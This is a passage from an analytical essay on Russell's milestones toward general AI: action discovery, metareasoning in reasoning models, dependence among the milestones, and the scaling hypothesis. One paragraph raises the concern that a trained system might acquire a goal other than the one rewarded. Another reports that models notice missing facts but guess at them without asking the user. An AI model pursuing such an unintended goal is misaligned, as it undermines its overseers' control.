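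1. It constructs features, which are signals computed from what it senses.
2. It turns promising features into subtasks, each of which is to make a feature high without giving up too much of its main reward.
3. It learns an option for each subtask.
4. It learns a model of what each option leads to.
5. It plans with these models and keeps the features that turn out to be useful.

In Russell's example, the robot might construct a feature that happens to be high when its body is vertical. Trying to raise that feature would give it a reason to learn to stand. It would then learn that standing usually leads to places from which it can walk, and its planner would start to use the option. No trainer would need to know what standing up was. The design directly addresses Russell's question, but it needs a good way to generate features and a network that can keep learning without catastrophic forgetting.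 OaK remains a research plan until someone builds the whole system and it works on hard problems, so it isn't yet evidence that the milestone is close.

Sutton doesn't think LLMs will reach general AI by themselves, and he told Sequoia Capital that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, want agents to learn from their own experience rather than from people. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. On this view, a fixed set of actions learned from text would never be enough, because it could not include every action an agent will need in its particular surroundings.

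One reply is that language already supplies a library of high-level actions. Russell writes that language and culture hand them down (p. 87), and an LLM trained on text containing millions of instructions acquires far more of them than any one person knows. A robot with an LLM can plan using skills such as opening a door, if another system turns those skills into movements. Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment also gives this reply some support. Their network learned by imitation, but it acquired units that reinforcement learning could recombine to solve new tasks. An agent starting from nothing would have had practically no chance of solving them.

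But the inherited library has gaps. On SkillsBench, human-made skills raised success most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the necessary procedure models had already learned in training. So in the fields with large gains, models lacked procedures that human specialists knew. Those gaps are fairly easy to fill, because someone can write the procedure down and the model can use it immediately. Physical skills are harder to supply this way, because a written description of standing up doesn't specify the motor currents needed to do it.

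The reply to Sutton is strong for a machine that does existing office work, because people have already named most of the actions it needs and can write down many of the missing ones. The reply is much weaker for a machine meant to do what nobody has done before. Buying a plane ticket replaced the letters and negotiations of 1910, and someone had to create that action without a description to read. Astra's shorthand suggests that a model can invent actions for the length of a game. To add to the library of actions as people do, it would have to recognise which ones are worth keeping and still have them months later.

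## Managing mental activity

A machine with a large library of actions still has to decide which to think about. Russell's fourth milestone, in *Human Compatible* (pp. 90–92), is for a machine to choose its computations so that it reaches good decisions quickly. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about next and when to stop.

Russell gives AlphaGo as an example of a machine that already does this in a narrow way. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. For each move, it performs millions or billions of units of computation, each of which adds a branch to a tree of possible continuations and evaluates the position at the end of that branch. The program chooses which part of the tree to explore next roughly according to its estimate of where exploring will improve its move. Its designers could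 work out a reasonable way of choosing because all the units are of the same kind.

Russell estimates that Lee probably performs no more than a few thousand units per move, but they are of many kinds. Lee divides the board into smaller contests and works out how they interact. He sets himself goals, such as keeping a group of stones alive, and thinks about how to achieve them. If his opponent makes a serious threat, he can rule out every move that doesn't answer it without considering each one.

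In 2019, Russell wrote that nobody knew how to organise such varied activity in a machine. He thought AlphaGo's simpler scheme could not possibly work in the real world, where an agent may have to look billions of small steps ahead and can do almost anything next.

### What a computation is worth

Russell had worked on the theory long before. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), he and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should judge a computation by how much it can expect the result to improve its decision. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate the idea as a formula, which comes to

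VOC(c) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

VOC(c) is the value of computation *c*. The agent's current beliefs are *b*, and its beliefs after it has the result are *b′*. U(a | b) is how good the agent expects action *a* to be, given *b*. "Max" picks out the best action, and E averages over the results the computation might have. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a value above zero, it should stop thinking and act.

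Suppose a player has two possible moves. Move A is worth 5, and move B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. She can compute B's value before choosing, but doing so subtracts 0.5 from her result. Without the computation, she should choose A, because B is worth only 4 on average. With it, she will choose B if it is worth 8 and A if B is worth 0, for an average of 6.5, which is an improvement of 1.5. Subtracting the 0.5 leaves a gain of 1, so she should do the computation.

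A computation has value only if it might change the decision. If A were worth 9, she would be just as uncertain about B, but finding out B's value would waste 0.5, because A would be the better move either way.

Working out this value exactly usually takes too long. The player would have to consider every possible result of every computation open to her, and deciding whether to spend time on that would need another calculation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that the value of a computation also depends on the later ones it makes possible. Suppose B is worth 8 if two facts about the position are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, and checking it takes time worth 0.25. After checking one fact, the player still expects B to be worth 4, so the check seems wasted, yet the two checks together are worth 1, as before. A player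 who judged the checks one at a time would therefore never start. Judging whole sequences would avoid this mistake, but there would soon be too many to consider, since ten kinds of computation allow ten billion sequences of ten.

A practical system needs a rough way to estimate which computations tend to be useful. AlphaGo's designers gave it a rule for this, but a system could also learn one from experience.

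### How training can teach a model to manage its thinking

Reasoning models learn to manage their mental activity as a by-product of learning to get answers right. The steps they write are their computations. In a line of text, a model can do a sum, set a subgoal, test an answer or abandon an approach, so when it chooses its next words, it also chooses what to compute. It ends its reasoning by producing a marker, and training can adjust the choice to stop like any other.

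Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and checks its work in four of those attempts. It gets three of the four checked attempts right, but only one of the four unchecked ones. Reinforcement learning rewards the four right attempts, three of which include a check, so the model becomes more likely to check its work next time. It can learn to backtrack in the same way, without anyone telling it that backtracking is useful.

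The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that this works on a large scale. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model by rewarding it only for giving the right final answer in the required format. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning, checked its results and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

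A model can only learn from habits it already shows occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models identical training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can use (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. From the start, Qwen had checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did.

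When the researchers showed Llama examples of these habits before the training, it caught up with Qwen, even if every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples padded with meaningless filler of the same length made no difference, so Llama had lacked particular ways of thinking rather than room to think. This suggests that the skill comes partly from people, whose writing contains checks and second thoughts that a base model can imitate.

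A reward for right answers alone gives the model little reason to stop early. De Sabbata and colleagues added one by building the value of computation into the reward:

reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The last is a penalty, γ, for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at one step. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average. Llama-3.1-8B then used 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 after similar training that rewarded only correct answers, and was about as accurate (63.5% against 61.9%). It shortened its reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones, so it had learned something about when to reason at length,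 not just to reason less. These were small models from 2024, but the experiment shows that a known method can teach a model to use fewer tokens.

### Whether effort follows difficulty

Models can also learn to spend more effort on harder problems without being penalised for the tokens they use. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the models wrote the most tokens on the problems that took people longest. Arithmetic took the least time and fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar match in problems where the solver must find the best explanation for some facts. Such problems have no formal structure that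 shows how hard they are.

This kind of match shows only that models put problems in roughly the right order by how much thinking time they need. A model that spent ten times too long on every problem would match people just as well.

Choosing a good method is closer to what Lee does. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether models do this. The task is like working out which two switches control a light from records of which switches were on and whether the light came on. One method checks each pair of switches against the records. Another goes through the records and crosses out every pair that each record rules out. With three switches there are only three pairs, and the models mostly checked them one by one. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs, and the models increasingly used crossing out, although nobody had rewarded them for saving effort.

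The Qwen models almost never crossed pairs out, however, when the light came on only if exactly one of its two switches was on. Hu and colleagues interpret this as sensible, because they think a record under that rule excludes too few pairs to make crossing them out worthwhile. But if each switch is on half the time, a record rules out half the wrong pairs on average, compared with at most 37.5% when the light needs both switches on. The rule may simply have been hard for the models to use.

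### Thinking too long and giving up too soon

Many models think far too long about easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 610 hard questions and 1,460 simple ones, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Every reasoning model averaged at least 100 tokens of reasoning per simple question, and most averaged more than 1,300. Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,600, which raised its accuracy from 95.9% to 98.1%. Whether that was a waste depends on how serious a mistake would be, but few people would want to wait for it.

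Models that didn't reason failed most of the hard questions. None of the 33 models both used few tokens on the easy questions and answered the hard ones accurately. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on a measure that combined the two, with 71.1%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the number of wasted tokens varied greatly between developers. For example, o3 needed only 235 tokens on the easy questions.

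A question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help a model answer it. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks. Reasoning helped most where each step depended on the one before, as in competition mathematics. It helped little with difficult factual questions, because reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned.

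A model that reasons for too long can also abandon a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cut off models' reasoning at successive points and used another model to extract the answer reached so far. It found that models often reached the right answer early and then drifted to a wrong one, mainly through errors in logic or in reading images. The remedy is not obvious, because a model, unlike the researchers, does not have the correct answer to compare against. A model that always stopped at its first answer would also lose the benefit of checking it.

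Other models drop a promising approach too soon. Yue Wang and colleagues called this "underthinking" in 2025. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports their finding that wrong responses contained 225% more tokens than right ones and switched lines of thought 418% more often. These figures don't prove that switching causes failure, since hard problems would produce more of both.

Comparing attempts at the same problem avoids this. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) did so with 400 coloured-grid puzzles and 4,091 human attempts. People who solved a puzzle had worked on it about 27% longer than people who failed at the same one, whereas the models' failed attempts ran longer than their successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, not between repeated attempts by one model. All the models had openly available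 weights, because researchers need to see the reasoning. The pattern was less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight mistakes.

Some of the people who failed quickly may have stopped because they judged that more work was unlikely to help, which is the right choice under the theory when the chance of success is small. Others may just have been bored. The models' long failures make sense given how developers usually train them. If training rewards a right answer and doesn't penalize extra tokens, even a tiny chance of success justifies using another thousand, though the person waiting for the answer would weigh them differently.

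Models do seem to detect, to some extent, when they are having difficulty. In Han-yu Wang's data, failed attempts at the grid puzzles contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of the same length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes what happens when a question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. Models often detect the gap early, but instead of pointing it out, they repeat themselves, express doubt and guess at what the user meant. They have information about their own difficulties but fail to act on it, for example by asking for the missing fact.

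### Control from outside the model

Part of the control lies outside the model. *Exstill* (2026) describes the options developers sell. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini has a thinking level. GPT-5 came with a router, a separate component that sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons longer.

Whether these arrangements count towards the milestone depends on what is being judged. Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools. By that standard, GPT-5's router is part of the system, so its good choices count. But when the user has to adjust a setting for each question, the user is doing the metareasoning.

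A user setting could still be useful even if a machine managed its own thinking perfectly. The formula for the value of a computation includes a penalty for the time it takes, and only the user knows whether she needs the answer in ten seconds or next week. If the setting specified how much delay matters, rather than a fixed amount of thinking, the model could still decide how much thinking each problem deserved.

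Effort settings don't fit neatly into either type. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open models from OpenAI at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem. On arithmetic, the models used almost the same number of tokens at each setting. They also used more tokens on problems that took people longer, to almost exactly the same degree at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how long a model may think, while the model learns in training how to divide its effort among problems.

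Larger models respond more to changes in the reasoning-effort setting. By Wani and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens on a set of graduate-level science questions at its "xhigh" setting as at "high", but its accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points. In some other cases, a higher setting lowered accuracy. A model that managed its thinking well would have left most of the extra allowance unused.

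### How far the milestone is met

There is a good case that models have largely met this milestone. Russell complained in 2019 that nobody knew how to organise many different kinds of computation. Reasoning models now combine calculation, checking, subgoals and changes of method in a single piece of reasoning. Developers achieved this by rewarding right answers, without working out the organisation themselves. The models use more computation on harder problems and can change method as a problem grows. They waste a lot of it, but the theory implies that perfect management is out of reach, and people also overthink trivial decisions. If penalising token use removes much of the waste, the remaining problem looks like engineering rather than a missing idea.

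Someone who disagrees can point out that failures at stopping are failures at the ability the milestone describes. Practice also doesn't reduce the thinking a model needs, whereas a child who counts every day soon does it with hardly any effort. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that models could count letters reliably by reasoning at length, but the computation required grew with the number of letters, and they had to repeat it every time because thinking leaves the weights unchanged.

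The more serious objection is that almost all of this evidence comes from tests that give the model a problem with a definite answer, while Russell's agent also has to decide which problems to think about. Suppose an AI agent looks after a small firm's accounts and spends the night tracing a two-dollar discrepancy. It may do this without wasting any tokens and still never consider that a tax return is due in the morning. None of the tests of overthinking would detect this mistake. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing for it, because players have to find out for themselves what matters, but it does not penalize thinking between moves.

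The first case is convincing for problems that someone has already set. Models manage their thinking on these problems well enough to be very useful, though a person would often know to stop sooner. There is much less evidence about how well models choose among problems. The agents that Sholto Douglas leaves alone for a day or two would accomplish little if they chose their problems badly. But programmers give their agents a clear goal and tests to pass, which determine much of what is worth thinking about.

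A better test would give an agent a long job, a fixed budget of tokens and several open questions, and then change how much depends on each question. In the example of the two moves, raising the value of A from 5 to 9 makes B no longer worth investigating. An agent that managed its own thinking would then stop investigating B without being told to.

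## Whether the milestones are independent

Russell discusses his four milestones separately, but reaching them may not take four separate advances. One idea might achieve several at once, or the lack of one milestone might delay general AI for decades after the other three are reached. Readers can't tell from the list alone, because it doesn't describe how the milestones are connected.

### Four kinds of dependence

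Two milestones can depend on each other in any of these ways:

- Their definitions overlap. Russell counts knowing which facts could affect traffic on the Bay Bridge as part of cumulative learning. But people work this out from everyday knowledge, which is common sense, so a machine that gets better at it makes progress on two items by learning one thing.
- One is a prerequisite for the other. An agent that must look billions of small steps ahead can't think about them one at a time. To manage its thinking in the real world, it first needs large actions to think about.
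- One advance achieves both, which makes it a shared solution. Training on text followed by reinforcement learning gave models most of their common sense and also taught them to check their work and change approach.
- The same money and researchers are behind both, so they tend to arrive at around the same time. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is pursuing agents that learn continually, and his OaK design would also have them discover their own actions. If the money ran out, work on both would stop, even if the two problems had nothing in common technically.

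Only the first kind concerns definitions, so milestones can have completely separate definitions and still arrive together. Recognising a cat in a photograph, translating a sentence and transcribing speech are different tasks, and none is defined in terms of another. Yet *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) points out that many-layered networks and a standard way of training them arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress on all three.

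### Mapping which milestones unlock others

*Artificial Canaries*, which first appeared in 2021, proposes a way to map prerequisites. Its name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A canary in AI would be a milestone that warns of rapid progress because reaching it makes many others possible. The method has three steps:

1. Experts identify milestones. Organisers ask them about what they know first-hand, such as the limits of the methods they use every day, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
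2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group can also decide that it means B is impossible without A.
3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks, which are the only way to reach something important. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on the limitations from Cremer's 25 expert interviews, described earlier. They drew the arrows without the experts and call the result "far from definitive". One chain runs from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for things nobody can observe directly, to reasoning about causes.

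They suggest three canaries. The first is a way of representing information that keeps its parts separate and tracks each part's role, as a reader must do to tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". The second is flexible memory, which they expect to make continual learning possible. The third is the ability to use concepts that don't appear in a scene, such as number or intention.

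Five years later, the first canary has not worked well as a warning. Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning, among other things. LLMs have become very good at both, but their developers did not first solve the representation problem separately. The networks may have formed such representations in training, in which case the arrows were right but nobody saw the canary until the later milestones had also arrived. Or the arrows may have been wrong. The prediction about flexible memory is still open, since models lack both flexible memory and continual learning in their weights.

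The paper anticipates some of this. It notes that new research may add arrows, which can turn an ordinary milestone into a canary, and that the milestones after a canary might follow too quickly for anyone to prepare. It also says that the method's accuracy can be learned only by using it and checking its predictions.

### A graph of Russell's four

Russell didn't draw a graph, but remarks scattered through *Human Compatible* suggest six arrows:

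| From | To | Russell's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Cumulative learning | Scientists get earlier concepts from what others wrote down (p. 83) |
| Language and common sense | Discovering actions | Language hands down a library of actions, which people combine into larger ones (p. 87) |
| Cumulative learning | Language and common sense | Reading requires knowledge (p. 81) |
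| Cumulative learning | Discovering actions | New concepts raise the rate of further discovery (p. 92) |
| Discovering actions | Cumulative learning | New actions raise it too (p. 92) |
| Discovering actions | Managing mental activity | A Go player thinks in units such as "keep this group alive" (p. 91) |

Three of the milestones have two outgoing arrows each, so none stands out as the canary. Managing mental activity has no outgoing arrows. The graph also contains loops, in which progress on one milestone helps with another, which in turn helps with the first. If the graph is right, the milestones are far from independent, and progress could speed up once a loop starts.

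However, the two arrows from page 92 are weaker than they look. Russell is describing a finished machine that already has all four abilities and uses its discoveries to make further discoveries. Researchers who work out how machines can form concepts won't necessarily find it easier to work out how machines can discover actions. The effect would carry over to research only if the unfinished machine were good enough to help with it.

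Later developments add another arrow to the graph, from language to managing mental activity. Reasoning models learned to manage their thinking on set problems before anyone had solved the discovery of actions. They could do this partly because they had picked up the necessary habits from human writing. Language now has three outgoing arrows, the most of any milestone. A reader with this graph in 2019 might have treated progress in language as a warning about the other milestones, but the new arrow is much easier to draw in hindsight.

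### What benchmark scores have in common

If one underlying advance improves many abilities, models that are good at one thing should tend to be good at others. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a method psychologists use on human test scores. Each model takes the place of a person, and each task takes the place of a test question (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). The analogy is mathematical and doesn't imply that models think like people.

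The first factor is the single score that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, which measures how much the models' results differ. In the simplest version of the calculation, if there are *k* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first factor explains this share:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Five uncorrelated benchmarks would give 20%, five with a correlation of 0.71 would give 77%, and five that ranked and spaced the models identically would give 100%.

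In people, the first factor usually explains 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). For AI models the share is higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75%. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found 81.5% for 83 models in six areas of creative work, and almost the same share after leaving out storytelling. Krakauer found 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models, found about 66%.

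Correlations between pairs of benchmarks are similarly high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

A 2023 study by Burnell and others, however, found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests, which must cover nearly all the relevant abilities for the number of factors to mean much. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people.

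Some of the correlation exists because AI has improved over time. A 2025 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, so a sample containing both will show strong correlations even between abilities with no technical connection. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point. When Krakauer compared each model with what its release date would predict, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, so models that are better at mathematics than their release dates predict tend to be better at programming too.

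The remaining correlation could come from a shared solution or from shared circumstances. Krakauer notes that developers train models on overlapping text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. A rich company can hire one team for mathematics and another for programming, and its model will lead in both even if the teams share no ideas. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a related objection about tests of human ability in 1916. If each test draws on many small abilities, and the tests have some of these in common, a general factor will appear without any single ability behind it.

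An experiment could separate these explanations better than a comparison of finished models. Researchers could train one of two copies of a model on a single ability and see what else improves. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites research of this kind, which found that reinforcement learning produced large gains in the area of training, but these often disappeared in other areas. This is evidence against a shared solution, at least for that stage of training.

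### What the correlations leave out

Factor analysis is of little use for studying the milestones AI has yet to reach. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so their correlation with any other test is undefined and researchers have to leave the test out. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so comparing them can't show whether memory and mathematical ability are correlated.

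ARC-AGI-3 was nearly in this position when it came out, because every leading model scored close to zero. Nobody could tell from those scores whether performance on the games would rise along with other abilities, but it rose steeply within six months.

Benchmarks also become less informative at the top of the scale. Krakauer treats a benchmark as losing its usefulness once leading models score above 90%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post about estimating a model's general capability from its benchmark results, roughly estimates the effect. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on a set of very hard mathematics problems determines an AI's general capability to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4 points.

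The studies therefore describe abilities that models have partly mastered. Current methods are already improving these abilities, so it isn't surprising that they improve together. An ability that current methods can't produce at all would stay near zero and drop out of the analysis. The high shares are good evidence that many of models' current abilities are connected, but extending this to the missing abilities assumes that they are of the same kind.

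Even where an ability varies between models, a high correlation with other abilities doesn't mean that models have much of that ability. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 0, 1 and 2 out of 100 for remembering lessons from one month to the next. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation, but none of the models can remember much.

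Real models are uneven in this way. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 overall but was no better at storing memories. GPT-6 Astra does well at ARC-AGI-3's games but much worse than people on common-sense questions about pictures and video. A strong general factor can coexist with large gaps between models and people, because the factor is calculated only from differences among models.

Krakauer argues that models are also becoming more specialised, but his evidence is weak. The first factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024 and 64% since September 2024, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. After removing the first factor from the five-benchmark results, he also found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, as if strength in one area came at the expense of another.

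Most of that is a result of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the first factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a good result on one benchmark has to be offset by worse results on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The exceptions may mean more. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming, which suggests two groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

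### The argument for 23 separate constraints

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, reaches the opposite conclusion from the one that a strong general factor suggests. The argument goes as follows:

1. General intelligence is the capacity to acquire and use skills in any field, given enough time and information.
2. Anything with this capacity must have certain properties, which Bakshi calls constraints. A property qualifies only if general intelligence needs it, if it doesn't follow from another on the list, if it has its own level of description, and if at least two research traditions support it. This reduced 30 candidates to 23.
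3. The levels belong to different disciplines. AI research describes computation, anthropology describes evolution and development, law describes rules and procedures, and economics describes incentives.
4. No law translates the terms of one level into those of another. Here Bakshi extends an argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made in 1974 about the sciences. Money, for example, can be coins, paper or an entry in a bank's computer, so no description in terms of physics covers all money and nothing else.
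5. A complete account of one constraint would therefore leave the others unexplained.
6. So no single advance in the design of AI, and no amount of scaling by itself, can produce AGI.

Bakshi examines six constraints in detail and treats the other 17 as candidates that need more evidence. The six are symbol grounding (connecting symbols to the things they stand for), causal reasoning, having a body, taking part in a culture that accumulates knowledge, taking part in institutions, and reasoning about the incentives of others. Bakshi argues that a system could ground every word perfectly and still lack causal reasoning, because it could know which things occur together without knowing what would happen if someone intervened.

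The list depends heavily on the claim that general intelligence needs each property. Humans are the only example, so it is hard to tell what any general intelligence must have from what people happen to have. Bakshi acknowledges this and considers the case stronger for symbol grounding and causal reasoning than for having a body. Taking part in institutions seems an especially doubtful requirement, since someone who grew up without courts or companies could presumably still learn new skills in any field, which is enough to meet the opening definition.

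### Whether separate descriptions mean separate problems

If all 23 constraints are necessary and nobody can explain one in terms of another, then solving one doesn't guarantee a solution to the rest. That is a useful warning against claiming that AGI will follow automatically once machines have bodies or can reason about causes. But Bakshi makes a much stronger claim, that no single advance could solve them all. One advance might still solve all of them even if they can't be explained in terms of each other, just as a student can learn both tax law and orbital physics with the same brain, though neither can be derived from the other.

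Fodor's argument doesn't close this gap, because it shows that many different mechanisms can produce the same higher-level property but doesn't show whether one mechanism can produce many such properties. Bakshi accepts that all the levels might exist in the same physical material. Bakshi's paper also declines to judge which designs might satisfy the constraints, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no single design could.

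The conclusion therefore needs evidence about how AI has developed. Bakshi argues that progress has rarely carried over from one level to another, noting that advances in language models have not improved robots' control of their bodies. Another of the paper's examples is ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% in December 2024. When a harder successor came out, similar models scored between single digits and roughly 20%. Such a fall is evidence that a skill was narrower than it looked, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 recovered within six months, which shows that the fall need not last.

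Bakshi makes five predictions and specifies what would refute each. One is that progress on symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. Bakshi would abandon this prediction if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within a year. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between categories is just below that threshold, though it covers other benchmarks and a longer period. Even a higher correlation would not show that one constraint reduces to the other, since shared funding could also produce it.

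Another prediction, which bears more directly on whether the constraints share a solution, is that no single innovation will bring significant gains on three or more constraints at two or more levels. A counterexample would have to appear in a published comparison with at least three models of the previous generation, and two independent groups would have to review it. Such a counterexample would show that Bakshi's conclusion about engineering is wrong, although the constraints could still be described separately.

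The argument is weaker still for Russell's list. Of the 23 properties, the closest to discovering actions and managing mental activity are planning over long periods and allocating attention, and Bakshi's table classes both as computational. Fodor's argument is about different levels, so it can't show that two properties on the same level are independent. For those, Bakshi relies on showing that a system could have either property without the other. That makes the properties distinct by definition, but one method could still produce both, just as the same kind of network learned to recognize images and to translate.

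## Whether one method could deliver all of them

Bakshi holds that no single advance could produce general AI. Other researchers have argued nearly the reverse, that one general way of training machines could supply all the missing abilities, given enough computing power. Their case comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. General learning methods that use more computing power have beaten methods that researchers designed by hand.
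2. The missing abilities help with the tasks on which developers train AI systems.
3. Training can reach those abilities with data and computing power that developers can obtain.
4. So the abilities will arrive without a separate breakthrough for each.

If this is right, Russell's four items all result from one process, and we can't judge how much work remains by counting them. The argument needs the third premise as well as the second, because an ability can be useful without being learnable. Perfect foresight, for example, would help with almost any task, but no amount of training will produce it.

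### Where the premises come from

The first premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first but later limited progress, while computing power kept getting cheaper. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let the machine make its own discoveries.

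Sutton's history gives the conclusion less support than it seems to. It shows which kind of idea tends to win, but it doesn't show that the field can do without new ideas. The statistical models that won at speech recognition were once new, and so were neural networks.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, applies the same lesson to AI research. He lists 58 possible building blocks of general AI, including options, causal reasoning and efficient continual learning, and calls the list "very partial". On what he calls the manual path, researchers must find the right version of every block and then make them all work together, although a block that works well with some may fail with others. Clune would rather have an algorithm learn the blocks by searching for good network designs, learning how to learn, and generating its own training environments. He considers this the more likely route to general AI,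 with "high uncertainty". He points out that it has worked once, when evolution produced the human mind from very simple beginnings, but admits that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation.

Rohin Shah objects to Russell that learning alone might be enough, and he cites Clune's proposal in support. If this is even possible, Russell's four breakthroughs may not be necessary. Shah thinks the disagreement also matters for safety. A system that gets its abilities from training might pick up a goal different from the one its trainers rewarded, and he suspects that this problem wouldn't arise if AI progressed as Russell expects.

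*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes the fullest case for the second premise. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. In a weaker version, which he attributes to the DeepMind of that time, researchers must still invent the brain's algorithms one module at a time and can then scale up each module. Russell's list fits the weaker version much better.

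Gwern follows a model through training to explain how the abilities might emerge. When the model guesses characters at random, its error is 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers the error to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. People reach about 0.7. After the easy gains, the model can improve only by getting harder things right, such as whether someone who died ten sentences ago can speak. Memorising works for a while, and a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need. But it can't store every sum on the internet, so the general method eventually predicts better.

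"Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, extends the premise from predicting to acting. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise a single reward. "On the universal definition of intelligence" (2026) explains this with a squirrel that hides nuts. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel needs perception, memory, motor control and some social intelligence, so an agent that became good enough at earning that reward would have acquired all of these abilities.

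The third premise has the least behind it. A sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, sets out the enthusiasts' reasoning, which starts from the claim that more computing power and data will keep lowering a model's prediction error without new conceptual advances. Gwern uses a formula for this that researchers had fitted to earlier models:

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in units of a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives an error of about 1.73. A thousand times more would lower the error to about 1.24. Gwern writes that he doesn't know what new abilities that improvement would bring, and knows of nobody who does. The formula predicts the error, but not whether lowering it from 1.73 to 1.24 would achieve any particular milestone.

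### Whether language models are the method Sutton meant

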